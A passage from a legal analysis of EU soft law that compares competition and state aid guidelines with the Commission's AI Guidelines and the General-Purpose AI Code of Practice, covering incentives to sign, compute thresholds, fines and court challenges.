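One of the 2025 letters concerned port operators, including APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk. They wanted to set minimum technical standards for electric container-handling equipment and buy it jointly, so that ports could replace diesel machines sooner. Participation was voluntary, each operator could still buy independently, and the plan limited how much demand they could pool and what information they could share. The letter may have given them the confidence to go ahead, but they had drawn up the plan before they received it.

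The other letter went to carmakers that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to patents used in connected vehicles. Germany's competition authority had already reviewed their group in 2024, according to Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory*. If the carmakers now proceed, the German review may have influenced their decision as much as the Commission's letter.

The Commission has also added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. De Brauw (2025) says the Commission was catching up with national authorities, particularly the Dutch one, that were already encouraging such agreements. A company that starts a joint environmental project may therefore be responding to its national authority, to customers or to other environmental rules. In 2025 the Commission gave its first opinion on a sustainability agreement in farming, for French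 wine producers, but it used a procedure set out in a binding regulation. A few letters and opinions are not enough to show that the new chapter has changed what companies do.

### Caution, over-compliance and lobbying

Companies may follow guidelines because their lawyers are cautious. National authorities told the Commission that businesses, especially smaller ones, found it hard to apply the vertical rules without a specialist. A client may blame a lawyer who approves a clause that later proves illegal, but will rarely discover that the lawyer ruled out a lawful one. If a lawyer removes a clause because of the guidelines, the guidelines have changed the contract, even if nobody at the company has read them. It is harder to know whether the lawyer would have given the same advice from the case law alone, though this is likely where the guidelines only restate the case law.

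Caution can also make companies do more than the Commission wants. Respondents to the 2019 consultation warned that suppliers might adopt the strictest national interpretation when authorities and courts disagreed. Some feared that companies would avoid new business models if they lost the safe harbour and had to assess each model individually. Many vertical restrictions benefit customers, so a contract with fewer restrictions is not always better. Commentary can also make guidelines sound firmer than they are. Crofts (2026) writes in *Large companies get new EU guidance on abusing market power* that the September 2026 guidelines create a "safe harbor" for smaller companies. If "safe harbor" refers to the 40 percent market share threshold, the label is too strong, because a company below the threshold can still be dominant.

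Companies also help to write the guidelines. The Commission consulted interested parties for three years before adopting the September 2026 text, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). It likewise added the 2010 clarification about physical shops in response to concerns that online sellers were benefiting from services other retailers paid for. If the Commission writes down what manufacturers already want to do, their later compliance is weak evidence that the guidelines changed their behaviour.

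Companies may follow some rules because they lobbied for them, so the best evidence comes from rules they opposed. In the 2019 consultation, mainly suppliers argued for loosening the ban on fixing resale prices, while distributors generally supported the ban. The ban is therefore a good test of whether the rules restrain suppliers, and the results are not encouraging. Lobbying is less of a problem for the evidence on leniency. Cartel members might have liked more generous terms, but so many would hardly have confessed without a reward.

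### When guidelines are most likely to work

A good test of the vertical guidelines would compare contracts before and after the Commission changed its guidance but not the regulation. In April 2018 the Commission's competition department published a brief on bans on selling through online marketplaces, which seems to fit because the regulation stayed the same. But the Court of Justice had ruled on such bans in *Coty* only four months earlier, so a manufacturer that added a ban that summer could have been following either the brief or the judgment.

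The existing evidence is strongest for guidance that companies can apply without guessing what the Commission means. In the 2019 consultation, most respondents who rated the rules on market shares and exclusive distribution were satisfied with the legal certainty they provided, while most who rated the rules on resale prices and online sales were not. Clear rules make it easier for a company to comply when it has some reason to, but they will not make it give up a profitable practice.

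Companies can change their behaviour because the guidance offers a benefit they can't get otherwise, as with immunity, or because it gives them a cheaper way to comply with a law that applies anyway, as with the vertical guidelines. In the second case, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the guidance rather than the law. In both cases, the benefit has to outweigh what the company gives up. The fall in leniency applications suggests that a reward can lose its appeal when another part of the law makes it more expensive to claim.

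Companies also have to believe they may be caught. The Commission has tried to make detection more likely by screening markets for suspicious behaviour and running an anonymous tip-off service. It receives roughly 150 messages a year through its whistleblower channels. The recovery in leniency applications after 2020 is consistent with companies responding to the risk of being caught, because it began while enforcement was increasing and before the Commission published its new guidance.

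## What does an AI developer gain by following the Guidelines and the Code?

In section 5.1 of the AI Guidelines, the European Commission explains how it will treat providers that sign the Code and those that do not. The treatment differs mainly in what the Commission will ask providers to prove and how often it will ask. It offers AI developers nothing as definite as cartel leniency, under which the first member to confess can escape its fine entirely.

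### The benefits of signing

The Commission will focus on monitoring whether providers that have signed the Code follow it. Suppose a provider has to show that it properly assessed the systemic risks of a new model. Article 55 of the Act does not specify how to assess them, but the Code does. A signatory can expect its discussions with the AI Office to be mainly about whether it followed the Code's method. A provider that has not signed must first persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough, and then show that it followed it.

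The Commission also says signatories will gain "increased trust" because they will be open about the measures they take. It links no concession to this trust, so a provider cannot tell what it is worth. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing also brings less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways, but the Commission does not estimate the saving.

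If the Commission fines a signatory, it may treat the company's commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor, but only if the company has implemented them. The Commission cites Article 101 of the Act, which gives this benefit some basis in binding law. However, the Commission does not specify a percentage reduction, whereas its Leniency Notice gives ranges for cartel members that cooperate.

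A provider that doesn't sign a chapter loses only that chapter's benefits. xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Another benefit expired on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. The Commission described this promise in two ways, and a cautious lawyer would have relied on the weaker one. In its Q&A on signing, the Commission wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. In its general Q&A on the Code, it left out "not necessarily" and added that the AI Office would not reproach them for violating the Act.

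William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that this leniency might create a two-tier system in which only signatories had protection during the first year. But the Commission could not fine any provider before August 2026, so the gap was smaller than the warning suggests. The promise of leniency mainly helped signatories that feared the Commission would later hold their first-year conduct against them.

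Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Membership could be worth more to a large developer than trust, because the Code leaves many details open and members have a chance to influence how the AI Office interprets them.

Signing the Code commits a provider to little in the long term. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and if the Code changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version. A provider can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing would attract attention, and the AI Office would then expect the provider to explain how it complied without the Code.

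### The costs of not signing

A provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the Code's. For example, the Code's transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. A provider that keeps its records in another format could show where they cover each item on the form and explain why it considers any missing item unnecessary.

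The gap analysis is only an example of what the Commission would accept. But a provider that chooses another kind of explanation will probably still have to discuss the Code, because officials will read the explanation with the Code in mind. The AI Office has set up a filing category for these reports, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists them among the documents that providers should send through its secure platform, alongside the safety frameworks and model reports that signatories submit under the Code.

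The Commission may also send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to their models to evaluate them. It says it will know less about how these providers comply and will need more detail, including about changes they make to a model after release. This reason is plausible and makes the extra requests look less like a punishment, but the requests create the same work for the company's lawyers whatever the reason.

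The Act requires non-signatories only to show that their alternative is adequate. The Commission added the gap analysis and the warning about more requests in its guidelines. Without those paragraphs, a non-signatory would still have to convince the AI Office but would know less about how to do so.

### Why a harmonised standard would be worth more

Unlike the Code, harmonised standards will bring a presumption of conformity, which would matter most in a dispute. Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider's tests of a model for dangerous behaviour were too shallow. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard that covered such tests, the Commission would have to show that the provider had not complied with the law. A provider that had followed only the Code could offer that as evidence of compliance.

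Some lawyers have blurred this distinction. Mondaq's *AI Act* tells companies that adhering to the Code should give them a presumption of compliance, which contradicts paragraph 100 of the AI Guidelines. A developer that signed the Code because of that advice would have overestimated its protection.

The Code is a stopgap, so a developer that builds its internal procedures around it risks having to rebuild some of them once the standards exist. The risk is small if the standards end up close to the Code, but nobody can know that yet. Meanwhile, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented other relevant technical standards, such as those on cybersecurity, but these do not bring a presumption either.

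### How large a fine can be

The value of these benefits depends on the penalties a provider could face. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to providers with turnover above 500 million euros.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
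| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The maximum fine is largest relative to turnover for small companies. It equals 5 percent of turnover for the provider with a turnover of 300 million euros and 75 percent for the one with 20 million. The Commission would have to justify a fine near the maximum. For large companies, the maximum is lower than in competition law, where a cap of 10 percent of turnover would allow a fine of 4 billion euros for the largest company in the table.

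The possible reduction might matter little to that company. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of a fine of 300 million euros, a quarter of the maximum, and expects signing to reduce the fine by a fifth. The expected fine is 30 million euros, so signing saves an expected 6 million, or 0.015 percent of turnover. The company would hardly change how it develops models for that amount, although signing might also make a fine less likely.

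Developers risk losing access to the EU market as well as being fined. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. A developer that had to withdraw its best model from the EU could lose more than the fine. But the Commission has not promised to exempt signatories from these measures. It gave them a weaker assurance, offering to cooperate closely in the first year so that they could release models without delay.

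### Who counts as a provider

The AI Guidelines also affect which companies the Commission will pursue. The Act's recitals suggest that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission combined these two criteria into a single measure, the amount of computing used in training, which reflects both.

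Under the Guidelines' indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 2.4 trillion.

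The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation paper with the final text. In a footnote, the Commission says it based the lower figure partly on models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It concluded that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover. The consultation therefore changed the substance of the Guidelines as well as the wording, and the higher threshold spared small developers.

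The Commission sets out exceptions to the criterion in paragraph 20. A model above the threshold is outside the rules if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech or only compose songs. A model below the threshold is covered if it is unusually versatile. In a Q&A on the guidelines, the Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A company whose model is just under the threshold therefore has a good indication, but no guarantee, that the rules do not apply to it.

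Hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that did, and another 126 that possibly did. The number must have grown since. But it doesn't show how many companies have duties under the Act, because one company may have many models, and some may be too specialised or not on the EU market.

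Frontier developers gain nothing from the 10^23 criterion, since their models use far more computing than that. They care more about the 10^25 threshold, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. That threshold is binding law, but the Commission explains in the guidelines which operations count towards it. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private, the Commission counts both, including the operations used for synthetic data that the developer discarded. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the developer could exclude the operations used to generate it and stay below the threshold.

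The Commission also excludes failed experiments, safety testing and the computing used to train a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. It accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. These choices matter to companies near the threshold, but not to a developer whose models exceed it many times over.

A developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced" models to rise over time, so a model only slightly above 10^25 may no longer be among them. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and must comply while the Commission decides. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk they address, so the developer cannot rely on them, and the argument is of little use to the companies with the strongest models.

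The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, which matters more to frontier developers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

A developer can sometimes reduce its duties by changing its model's licence. The Commission does not regard a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A developer that removed such a clause could be exempt from the documentation duties, provided it met the other conditions and the model posed no systemic risk.

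### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others developed, and without a rule on modifications they might worry that this makes them providers. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a bank that trains an existing model on its own documents becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

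Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations and the bank uses 5 × 10^21. The threshold is a third of the original, or 2 × 10^24, which is 400 times what the bank uses, so the bank has no duties as a provider. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft set the threshold for an ordinary model at a third of 10^22, or about 3.3 × 10^21, regardless of the original's size, so the bank would have had those duties.

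If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original used, the Commission sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore create legal duties for its customers. For example, if a model took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this may use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, but a company that does not know may use only a tenth of that.

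A company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own modification and the data it used, and its copyright policy only has to cover that data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to cross the threshold in 2025 and said it had written the criterion mainly for the future.

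These rules probably give more practical help than anything in section 5.1. A bank's lawyer can settle the question by comparing two numbers. As with market-share thresholds in competition law, the companies that benefit most are those that learn they don't have to do anything.

### Has the Commission revised the guidelines?

The July 2025 text still appears to be the current one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official download page, is dated 18 July 2025. Some sources give later dates. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), for example, dates the Guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but both dates look like mistakes because the contents it describes match the original, including the threshold of 10^23 operations.

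The Commission has instead explained the text in separate documents. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an AI Office document that answers companies' questions on topics such as modified models, energy consumption and incident reports. Publishing explanations is quicker than revising the text, but a company now has to read several documents to learn what the Commission thinks.

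The Commission could revise the guidelines at any time. It has said it may amend or withdraw them in light of experience, court rulings or changes in technology. It also describes training compute as an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A company planning a model for 2028 therefore cannot assume that today's thresholds will still apply.

### Is the Code compulsory in practice?

William Fry argued in 2025 that the supposedly voluntary Code had become close to a baseline for proving compliance. The first formal requests for information, in August 2026, support this view. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concluded from them that the AI Office expects companies that have not signed the Code to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

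This goes further than the law, which requires providers to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but lets them use measures entirely different from the Code's. Mätzler's summary is also only one lawyer's reading of what officials expect. Still, a company supervised by the AI Office will find it easier to show that it does roughly what the Code describes than to defend a completely different approach. State aid guidelines influence governments in a similar way.

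However, unlike a government, an AI developer does not have to wait for approval, and the prospect of more questions is a mild deterrent for a company that already employs many lawyers. The developer may not get many formal requests at first. According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

Signing also has a disadvantage. The Act's duties are vague, so a provider can argue about what they require. A signatory has less room to argue, because officials can compare its conduct with the Code's specific measures. The European Commission says the Code creates no new obligations, and it cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code. But a broken commitment would be an obvious place to start looking for a breach of the Act.

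Neither signing nor refusing burdens a large developer much, then, so its choice may depend more on whether it objects to the Code's contents. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and its executive Joel Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI gave up the benefits of two chapters. Neither decision suggests that section 5.1 worried these companies, although it may have led others with no strong objection to sign.

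The incentives are probably stronger for a small company that has to comply but cannot afford to design its own method. It gets a ready-made form and a list of measures, and a 15 million euro fine could ruin it. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a similar divide. An AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information, even through the training-data summary the Act requires. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the larger companies may have been waiting to see whether it would seriously enforce the rules.

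## Could the AI Guidelines and the Code bind the Commission or be challenged in court?

A company that relies on the AI Guidelines or the Code risks the Commission later taking a different view. How much the self-binding effect from the pipe cartel case would help an AI developer depends on how firmly the Commission committed itself and whether the dispute is about the Commission's discretion or what the law means.

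### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a small company distils a language model from a larger one. The training takes 7 × 10^22 floating-point operations, counted by the method in the AI Guidelines. The Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model starts at 10^23, so the company concludes that the Act's rules do not apply to it, writes no copyright policy and publishes no summary of its training data. But the model proves as versatile as models several times its size, and two years later the Commission fines the company for breaching Article 53.

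The company would start with paragraph 9, where the European Commission calls the Guidelines the interpretation "on which it will base its enforcement action". In the pipe case, the Commission similarly published a method and announced that it would use it. The company could add that the Commission chose a computing threshold because it wanted conditions that are "simple to check". A threshold is not simple to check if a company below it must still test everything its model can do. The company could also complain of unequal treatment if the Commission had not acted against similar models.

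The Commission could reply that it never departed from the Guidelines. It called the criterion "indicative", and it wrote in paragraph 20 that a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. In paragraph 9, it wrote that it would have to assess each case individually. A claim of legitimate expectations requires a clear and unconditional assurance, which is hard to find in a criterion with a stated exception.

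In paragraph 116, the Commission reserves the right to withdraw or amend the Guidelines. This helps it less, because that right doesn't entitle it to ignore the Guidelines until it does so. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^22 in 2027, the company could hardly object to having to comply from then on, but it could still argue that the old threshold should protect it from a fine for the years before.

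The self-binding effect limits the Commission's discretion, but the Commission has no discretion over what counts as a general-purpose AI model, because the Act defines the term. A company whose model meets that definition has had duties since it released the model, whatever the Commission wrote. The Commission does have discretion over whether to open a case and how large a fine to impose, so the Guidelines can protect the company from a penalty more easily than from the duty itself.

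Article 101 of the Act supports the same conclusion, because it allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A company that carefully calculated that its training compute was below the published figure has a good argument that it was not negligent. The Court of Justice rejected similar excuses in competition law in *Schenker* (2013), where it held that companies could not escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer or a national authority had considered their agreement lawful. But one of its reasons was that national authorities have no power to declare an agreement lawful under EU competition law. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, so a company has more reason to rely on what it publishes.

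The EU courts would most likely let the Commission demand compliance in future but cancel or reduce the fine, which Article 101 allows them to do themselves. The fine might stand if the company had advertised the model as an assistant for any task, because it could then hardly claim that it had no reason to think of paragraph 20.

Other passages give companies more to rely on. In paragraph 88, the Commission lists arrangements that it would not regard as charging for an open-source model, such as selling optional support for a model that anyone can use freely. In paragraph 111, it says that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 need not retrain them, or make them unlearn data, in certain circumstances, for example where information about the training data is no longer available, but they must disclose and justify this. A provider that did so would have a specific assurance to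 rely on, much like the cartel members that relied on the Leniency Notice.

### A signatory accused of a breach

Suppose a large developer has signed the whole Code. The safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires it to have independent external evaluators test a new model. If it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The developer does all this and releases the model. After a serious incident, the Commission claims that the testing was inadequate under Article 55.

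The developer would point out that the Act lets it rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. But independent experts wrote the Code, and the self-binding effect applies to an authority's own promises. The developer therefore needs an act in which the Commission endorsed the Code's content, and the best candidate is the adequacy assessment.

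The Commission published this assessment as an opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission found that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission acted under Article 56(6) of the Act, left the European Artificial Intelligence Board to publish its own assessment, and noted that the Code might later need adapting. The Commission thereby told providers that they could use the Code, but it did not make the Code law, because opinions are not binding.

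The Commission does not appear to have adopted an implementing act for the Code before the July 2026 regulation removed that option. In April 2026, the Commission still described the Code on its website as a voluntary tool that it and the Board had confirmed as adequate.

The opinion can still help the developer. The Fining Guidelines are not binding law either, yet the Commission needs good reasons to depart from them. The Commission has found that the Code covers Article 55 adequately, so it would have to explain why following the Code was not enough in this case. If it did not explain this properly, the developer could win in court and then be fined again, as happened to the envelope maker Printeos.

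The Commission would answer that the developer had fair warning when it signed the Code. The Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the reservation that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The Commission would probably not need this argument, because it could instead deny that the developer had followed the Code. Many of the safety measures require "state-of-the-art" methods, and signatories accept that they must interpret the measures in light of their purpose and any guidance from the AI Office. Officials could say that a developer that began looking for evaluators a month before release did not start early, or that it underestimated the uncertainty. A signatory is best protected where the Code gives a number. The chapter says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer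 that allowed 25 is safer than one that allowed "sufficient" time, although the Commission could still argue that its model was an exception.

As with the small company, the Commission could defend an order to do more testing more easily than a fine. A fine under Article 101 requires at least negligence, and a company that carried out measures the Commission had called adequate was probably not negligent.

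### What made guidelines effective in the older fields

Competition and state aid law suggest several conditions under which companies or governments follow nonbinding texts. The AI rules meet some of them.

| Condition | Competition law | State aid law | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | No, national authorities and courts also apply the law | Yes, for deciding whether aid is compatible | Yes |
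| Approval in advance | No, not since 2004 | Yes, unless a regulation exempts the aid | No |
| Consent of those addressed | No | Sometimes, for changes to existing schemes | Partly, for signatories of the Code |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of turnover | No, but recipients may have to repay aid | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Body of past cases | Large | Large | Almost none |

State aid guidelines have influence mostly because governments need the European Commission's approval to grant aid, as in Slovenia's bank rescue. The closest equivalent for AI is in paragraph 102 of the AI Guidelines, where the Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while training a model, so that they can release it on time. These talks may resemble the ones governments hold before they notify aid. But if the AI Office is slow or undecided, the developer can release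 the model anyway. Unlike in state aid cases, where delay weakens the government's position, delay here weakens the Commission's, because it must then gather evidence and act against a product that people already use.

The AI Guidelines have an advantage over competition guidelines because the Commission is the only enforcer. National authorities may disregard competition guidelines, as *Expedia* showed. The small company with the distilled model has to persuade only the Commission and, if necessary, the EU courts.

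Signing the Code only partly resembles the consent that made the synthetic fibre rules binding on France. Those governments had accepted rules for existing aid under a Treaty procedure, and the AI Act does not give a signature the same effect. A signature matters more as evidence, because a developer that had promised to arrange external evaluation would find it awkward to tell a court that such evaluation is unreasonable.

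Competition guidelines largely restate judgments, so a company that follows them is mostly following the courts. The AI Guidelines have no past cases to restate and rest instead on the Act's definitions and recitals, so a court could reject more of them. The lack of cases also leaves a developer's lawyers with little else to consult, and even a doubtful interpretation is useful if it comes from the Commission, the only authority that can fine their client.

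The AI Guidelines and the Code will probably influence AI developers less than state aid guidelines influence governments, mainly because developers do not need approval. On questions a developer can answer with a calculation, they will probably be at least as influential as competition guidelines, because no national authority can disagree.

### What national courts can still decide

National courts still hear claims against developers under other laws. The Commission says in paragraph 7 of the AI Guidelines that they cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws, including those on liability.

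The Code contains a similar reservation about copyright. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright", which is for the national courts and the Court of Justice to interpret. Following the chapter helps a developer show that it has the copyright policy Article 53 requires, but doesn't show that the developer's copying was lawful.

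For example, a publisher might object to text and data mining in its website's terms of use, but not in robots.txt, the file in which site owners list what crawlers should leave alone. A signatory's crawler would check the file, find no objection and copy the articles. The Code commits signatories to respecting robots.txt and certain other machine-readable signals, but it leaves rightsholders free to object in any appropriate manner. If a national court decides that objecting in the terms of use was enough, the developer has infringed copyright, even though it kept its commitments and the Commission could be satisfied with its policy.

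National courts can also change what the Code requires. Signatories promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. A judgment against a piracy site can therefore add it to the sites signatories must not crawl, without anyone amending the Code.

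Sometimes a national judge will have to interpret the AI Act. For example, a software company might buy a model under a contract in which the seller promises that it meets all its duties under the Act. If the buyer and seller disagree over whether the seller is a provider, the judge will have to decide what "provider" means. The *Grimaldi* duty to take recommendations into consideration probably extends to the AI Guidelines, but the judge could still disagree with them or refer the question to the Court of Justice. The buyer could also complain to the AI Office, since the Act gives this right to companies that build on a model, but it would not get damages that way.

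A technical standard would not necessarily settle such a dispute either. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier for breach of contract after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The crushed stone it had bought contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, and that it could therefore interpret it, although a private organisation had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published its reference in the Official Journal, and complying with it had legal effects. But the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken the contract. A developer that follows a future AI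 standard may thus have a presumption in its favour against the Commission and still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

### Can a company have the texts annulled?

Article 263 of the Treaty gives companies two months to ask the EU courts to annul certain acts of the EU institutions, but it excludes recommendations and opinions. Belgium challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on how governments should protect consumers and minors from the risks of online gambling, arguing that the Commission had no power to issue it. The General Court dismissed the case without deciding that question. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the dismissal in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), finding that the recommendation was not meant to have binding effects. The Advocate General had proposed letting the case proceed, partly because recommendations can influence governments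 without binding them.

The ruling leaves a narrow opening for a challenge, because the courts look at an act's content as well as its title. They can annul a Commission text that is labelled guidance but imposes a new duty. In 1991 the Court annulled a Commission "code of conduct" that added to governments' duties to report irregularities in EU spending. A company challenging the AI Guidelines on this ground would probably cite paragraph 95, where the Commission writes that providers who do not follow the Code "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office. The Act lets these providers demonstrate compliance by other means but does not expressly impose a general duty to report those measures to the Office.

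The case is still weak. The Commission would say that paragraph 95 describes what it expects. A company would also have to show that the paragraph affected it directly, which the fertiliser makers failed to do for their list of sectors. France did not have to show this in 1991, because governments can challenge binding acts without proving that the acts affect them. The Code would be even harder to challenge, because independent experts wrote it and the Commission's assessment of it is an opinion.

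Indirect challenges are more promising. In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should develop products for ordinary customers. According to Agence Europe, banks were to design products for their target customers, test them before and during marketing, and fix any problems. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced in a notice that it complied with the guidelines and would apply them to French banks. The French Banking Federation challenged that notice before France's highest administrative court in November 2017, and the French court asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid, according to the ACPR's *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking* (2021).

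In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice held that nobody could bring a direct action against the guidelines, because they were not binding. But it reviewed their validity at the French court's request, and upheld them. *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, a commentary on the judgment, calls this reasoning rather ambiguous, since the Court reviewed the legality of a text it considered nonbinding. The result makes practical sense, however, because otherwise an EU body could exceed its powers in guidelines and nobody affected could obtain a ruling.

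An AI developer cannot challenge the AI Guidelines the way the banks did, because no national supervisor applies them to it. It could question their validity in a private dispute before a national court, such as the one over the software contract. Otherwise it needs a Commission decision to challenge, most obviously a fine, as in the pipe case.

A developer can also go to court without waiting for a fine, by challenging a decision that rejects its argument that a model above 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk. The European Commission says in the AI Guidelines that it will give reasons for such a decision, and will first send the company a draft and let it respond and see the Commission's file. The company could challenge the final decision in the General Court, but it would have to comply while the case was pending. The banks waited more than three and a half years for their ruling,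 and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that period.

A company also rarely needs to have the AI Guidelines annulled, because it can challenge the Commission's interpretation of the Act instead. For example, the Commission considers some models to be on the market when a developer only uses them internally. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a developer could argue that it supplies nothing to anyone. If a court agreed, the Commission could no longer rely on that passage of the Guidelines, even if it had never been annulled.

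It is unclear whether any case about these texts is pending. The two-month deadline for a direct action against the July and August 2025 texts has long passed, so a new challenge would have to start from a later decision or a dispute in a national court.

### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

The most developed argument for such a challenge dates from April 2025, when experts were still drafting the Code. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Martin Ebers argued that the third draft created duties that were not in the Act. Ebers objected that a code should clarify the law and that the Parliament and the Council should decide on anything more, but did not claim that the duties were unreasonable.

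Ebers also criticised the procedure. An EU regulation governs how standardisation organisations draft harmonised standards, but Article 56 of the Act sets few rules for writing a code. Nearly 1,000 participants worked to a very short timetable, with no meaningful role for standardisation experts and no input from the Parliament. Ebers expected the Commission to approve the Code by implementing act, which would give it a presumption of conformity. Ebers thought the Court of Justice would then treat the Code as part of EU law, as it does harmonised standards, and require it to comply with the rule of law. An implementing act may not amend or supplement the law it implements, so approving the extra duties would have exceeded the Commission's powers.

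The drafters removed one of the three measures that Ebers criticised and kept the others in altered form.

| Measure in the third draft | Ebers's objection | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| External assessment of models with systemic risk | The Act requires evaluations, but not by outsiders | Kept, with exceptions |
| Checking whether data from third parties came from crawlers that respect robots.txt | The Act contains no such duty | Removed |
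| Reducing the risk that models produce infringing content | Neither the Act nor the copyright directive requires it | Kept, with new wording |

A developer can go without external evaluation if its search for outside evaluators fails, as described above, or if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks a developer has already found acceptable. These exceptions make the measure easier to satisfy, but a developer with a much more capable model must still try to hire outside evaluators.

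Removing the measure on data scraped by others has less effect than it seems. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) required signatories to make only reasonable efforts to obtain information, for instance by looking at the supplier's website. It did not require them to check individual works. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry saw the removal as leaving a blind spot. The final text states that copyright law still applies to data scraped by others, so a developer that stops checking avoids some paperwork but still bears the legal risk.

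The draft called for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising copyrighted works so thoroughly that it repeatedly reproduced them. Communia (2025) recalls that the chair was reconsidering the wording because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final version instead requires proportionate safeguards against infringing output and no longer mentions repetition. It also calls for developers of open-source models to warn users against infringing uses, whereas the draft had exempted them from the corresponding ban. In these respects the final measure goes further than the one Ebers criticised.

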